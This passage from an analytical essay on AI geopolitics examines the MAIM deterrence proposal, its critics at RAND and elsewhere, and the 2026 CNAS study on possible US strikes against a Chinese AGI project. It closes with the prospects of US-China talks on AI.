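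Hendrycks and Schmidt reasoned from the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The first country to reach that stage might then pull steadily further ahead, until it had a superintelligence and its rivals were at its mercy. A rival that saw this coming would face a national emergency and might threaten to sabotage the project, most simply by a cyberattack on its data centres. They argued that if every government expects this, none will try to build superintelligence alone, because trying would provoke an attack. They therefore wanted the United States to make the threat explicit, improve its ability to launch cyberattacks, and watch foreign AI projects more closely. They also wanted tighter controls on AI chips, with records as careful as those for uranium, and more chip manufacturing in the United States.

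R1 fits this proposal poorly, because sabotage works only if the attacker can find a project before it succeeds. DeepSeek needed only a small cluster, and most Americans first heard of R1 when anyone could already download it. The proposal makes more sense for projects that need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph. It is uncertain whether superintelligence would need them, though Amodei and others who expect it soon generally think so.

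Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote the main critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, for RAND. They doubted that conventional weapons could hit enough targets. They also saw no obvious point at which to attack, since AI improves gradually and intelligence about a rival's progress would be poor. They warned that each government would study the other's laboratories with growing suspicion, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

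Mazarr added in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the analogy with nuclear weapons is backwards. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. It also rewards a country for finishing before anyone can stop it, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects replies to several of these points. A threat can deter even when it is unclear exactly what would trigger it. Russia does not know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is presumably more careful because one might. An attacker could also begin with small cyberattacks and escalate only if the project continued, which would give both sides time to negotiate. And mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in the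 1930s, so attacks on civilian AI projects might become plausible even if they seem outlandish today.

These replies are fairly convincing on whether a threat could deter, but less so on whether it would be safe, because a country under small attacks may hide its project or speed it up. Delaney also assigns rough probabilities to the steps in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

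| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, that threatened or actual sabotage restrains the leading country. The chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the steps are not fully independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight. But someone who accepts them should think that a larger surprise carries a substantial risk of force, far higher than was plausible for R1.

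Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. This supports the prediction more than the policy, because in an equilibrium neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone, but both may still be worse off than if they had both chosen differently.

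A simple example, separate from Root's model, shows why. Suppose that sabotaging a rival is worth g to the attacker, that it costs the attacker r in expected retaliation and other expenses, and that it costs the victim s. Whatever the rival does, a country gains from sabotage if:

g > r

If both governments sabotage each other, each ends up with g − r − s, which is worse than mutual restraint whenever s is greater than g − r. They could therefore sabotage each other's AI projects for sensible reasons and both regret it. After R1, g was very small because the model was public and others had matched it. If a rival were about to reach AGI in secret, g could be very large, and only a larger r would deter sabotage.

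The value of an attack also depends on how long it delays the rival. Destroying nine-tenths of a country's AI chips would set it back by about 1.7 years, by the formula and rate of progress used earlier for chip controls. The delay would be shorter if the country bought new chips or took over chips its companies use for other work. Robert Johnson found the same difficulty in 1964. An attacker who wanted more than a year or two would have to keep attacking, and the rival would be unlikely to tolerate that for long.

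Critics of MAIM have proposed making attacks less useful. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its data centres, spreads them out and keeps its own AI close to the best. He accepts that the promises alone would not remove suspicion. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to be able to withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, whichever country gets there first. Such protection lowers g for both countries but conflicts with MAIM. Delaney points out that a government committed to deterrence by sabotage might prefer AI companies not to adopt the best computer security, so that rivals could monitor and disrupt their work without bombs. Few governments would accept that, since the same weaknesses would let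 in thieves.

### The CNAS study and the argument over strikes

MAIM treats sabotage as a general feature of competition between great powers. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, asked more specifically what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes nine recommendations. One is that officials hold an exercise to work out when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, to track the inputs AGI would need, and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing.

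Most press coverage of Stokes's study was about bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, joked that Stokes wanted to flatten the competition. Stokes asks what would follow if AGI arrived but does not predict whether it will, although Wilkins wrote that the study assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost.

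The strikes described in the coverage do come from Stokes, who lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options. The military ones include attacks on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the AGI is finished. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. But *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes him calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

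William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, replied that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it would be extremely reckless to attack them over what they might do in future. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would answer such an attack with missiles against the American mainland, not just targets in Asia, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News. Hu does not speak for the government, but the threat is believable enough to take seriously, since China has the missiles and would be under great pressure at home to respond.

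Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's study is not American policy but argued that openly discussing such strikes damages relations. The worry is reasonable, because Chinese leaders who come to expect an attack have more reason to hide their AI projects, and hidden projects would make American leaders more nervous. But a government that has never studied the question is more likely to decide badly if it has to act quickly. The officials who examined strikes on China in 1963 and 1964 rejected them. An exercise of the kind Stokes recommends could well reach the same result, and it would be safer to hold it in private.

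By September 2026 a well-known think tank had published Stokes's study, whose list of options included air strikes, even though Stokes, citing Epoch AI, still believed that the United States was months ahead. There was no comparable public debate about attacking DeepSeek when R1 was released in January 2025. People can therefore become more willing to discuss force as AI becomes more important, even if no single surprise prompts them.

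An existing war would probably weaken restraint further. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iran was already in conflict with the United States and the sites were in the Gulf, so they were an easy way to hurt an enemy. Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building AGI, but the strikes made attacks on data centres an established part of war. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. President Johnson's advisers made the same exception for war in 1964, when they considered attacking China's nuclear sites. A moderate AI surprise during a war over Taiwan may therefore be more dangerous than a very large one in peacetime.

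### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. Officials met in Chengdu in July to discuss distillation, among other subjects, and the two leaders were due to discuss AI again in Washington in September. Stokes did not expect the September meeting to produce a breakthrough on the main questions, and his best case was that both sides would find it "constructive".

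A working channel between Washington and Beijing would help most with misunderstandings. If an AI system made by a Chinese company broke into American networks by accident, or if an American agency mistook a new data centre for a secret AGI project, Chinese officials could explain quickly and might offer some evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. In RAND's exercises, the players first struggled to find out whether the claims about AGI were true.

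Talking is much less useful when nobody can enforce a promise. If China were close to AGI, Xi could assure Trump that he would not abuse it, but he would say so whether or not he meant it. The channel would help then only if it had already produced something more solid, such as agreed tests of new models or a way to check what large data centres are doing. These would take years to negotiate, and a government that expected to be ahead might not want them.

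A call during a crisis might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, although the two countries had a telephone line for that purpose. Beijing has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure, so a channel run by civilian officials who meet regularly about AI might be more likely to stay open in a crisis than a military one.
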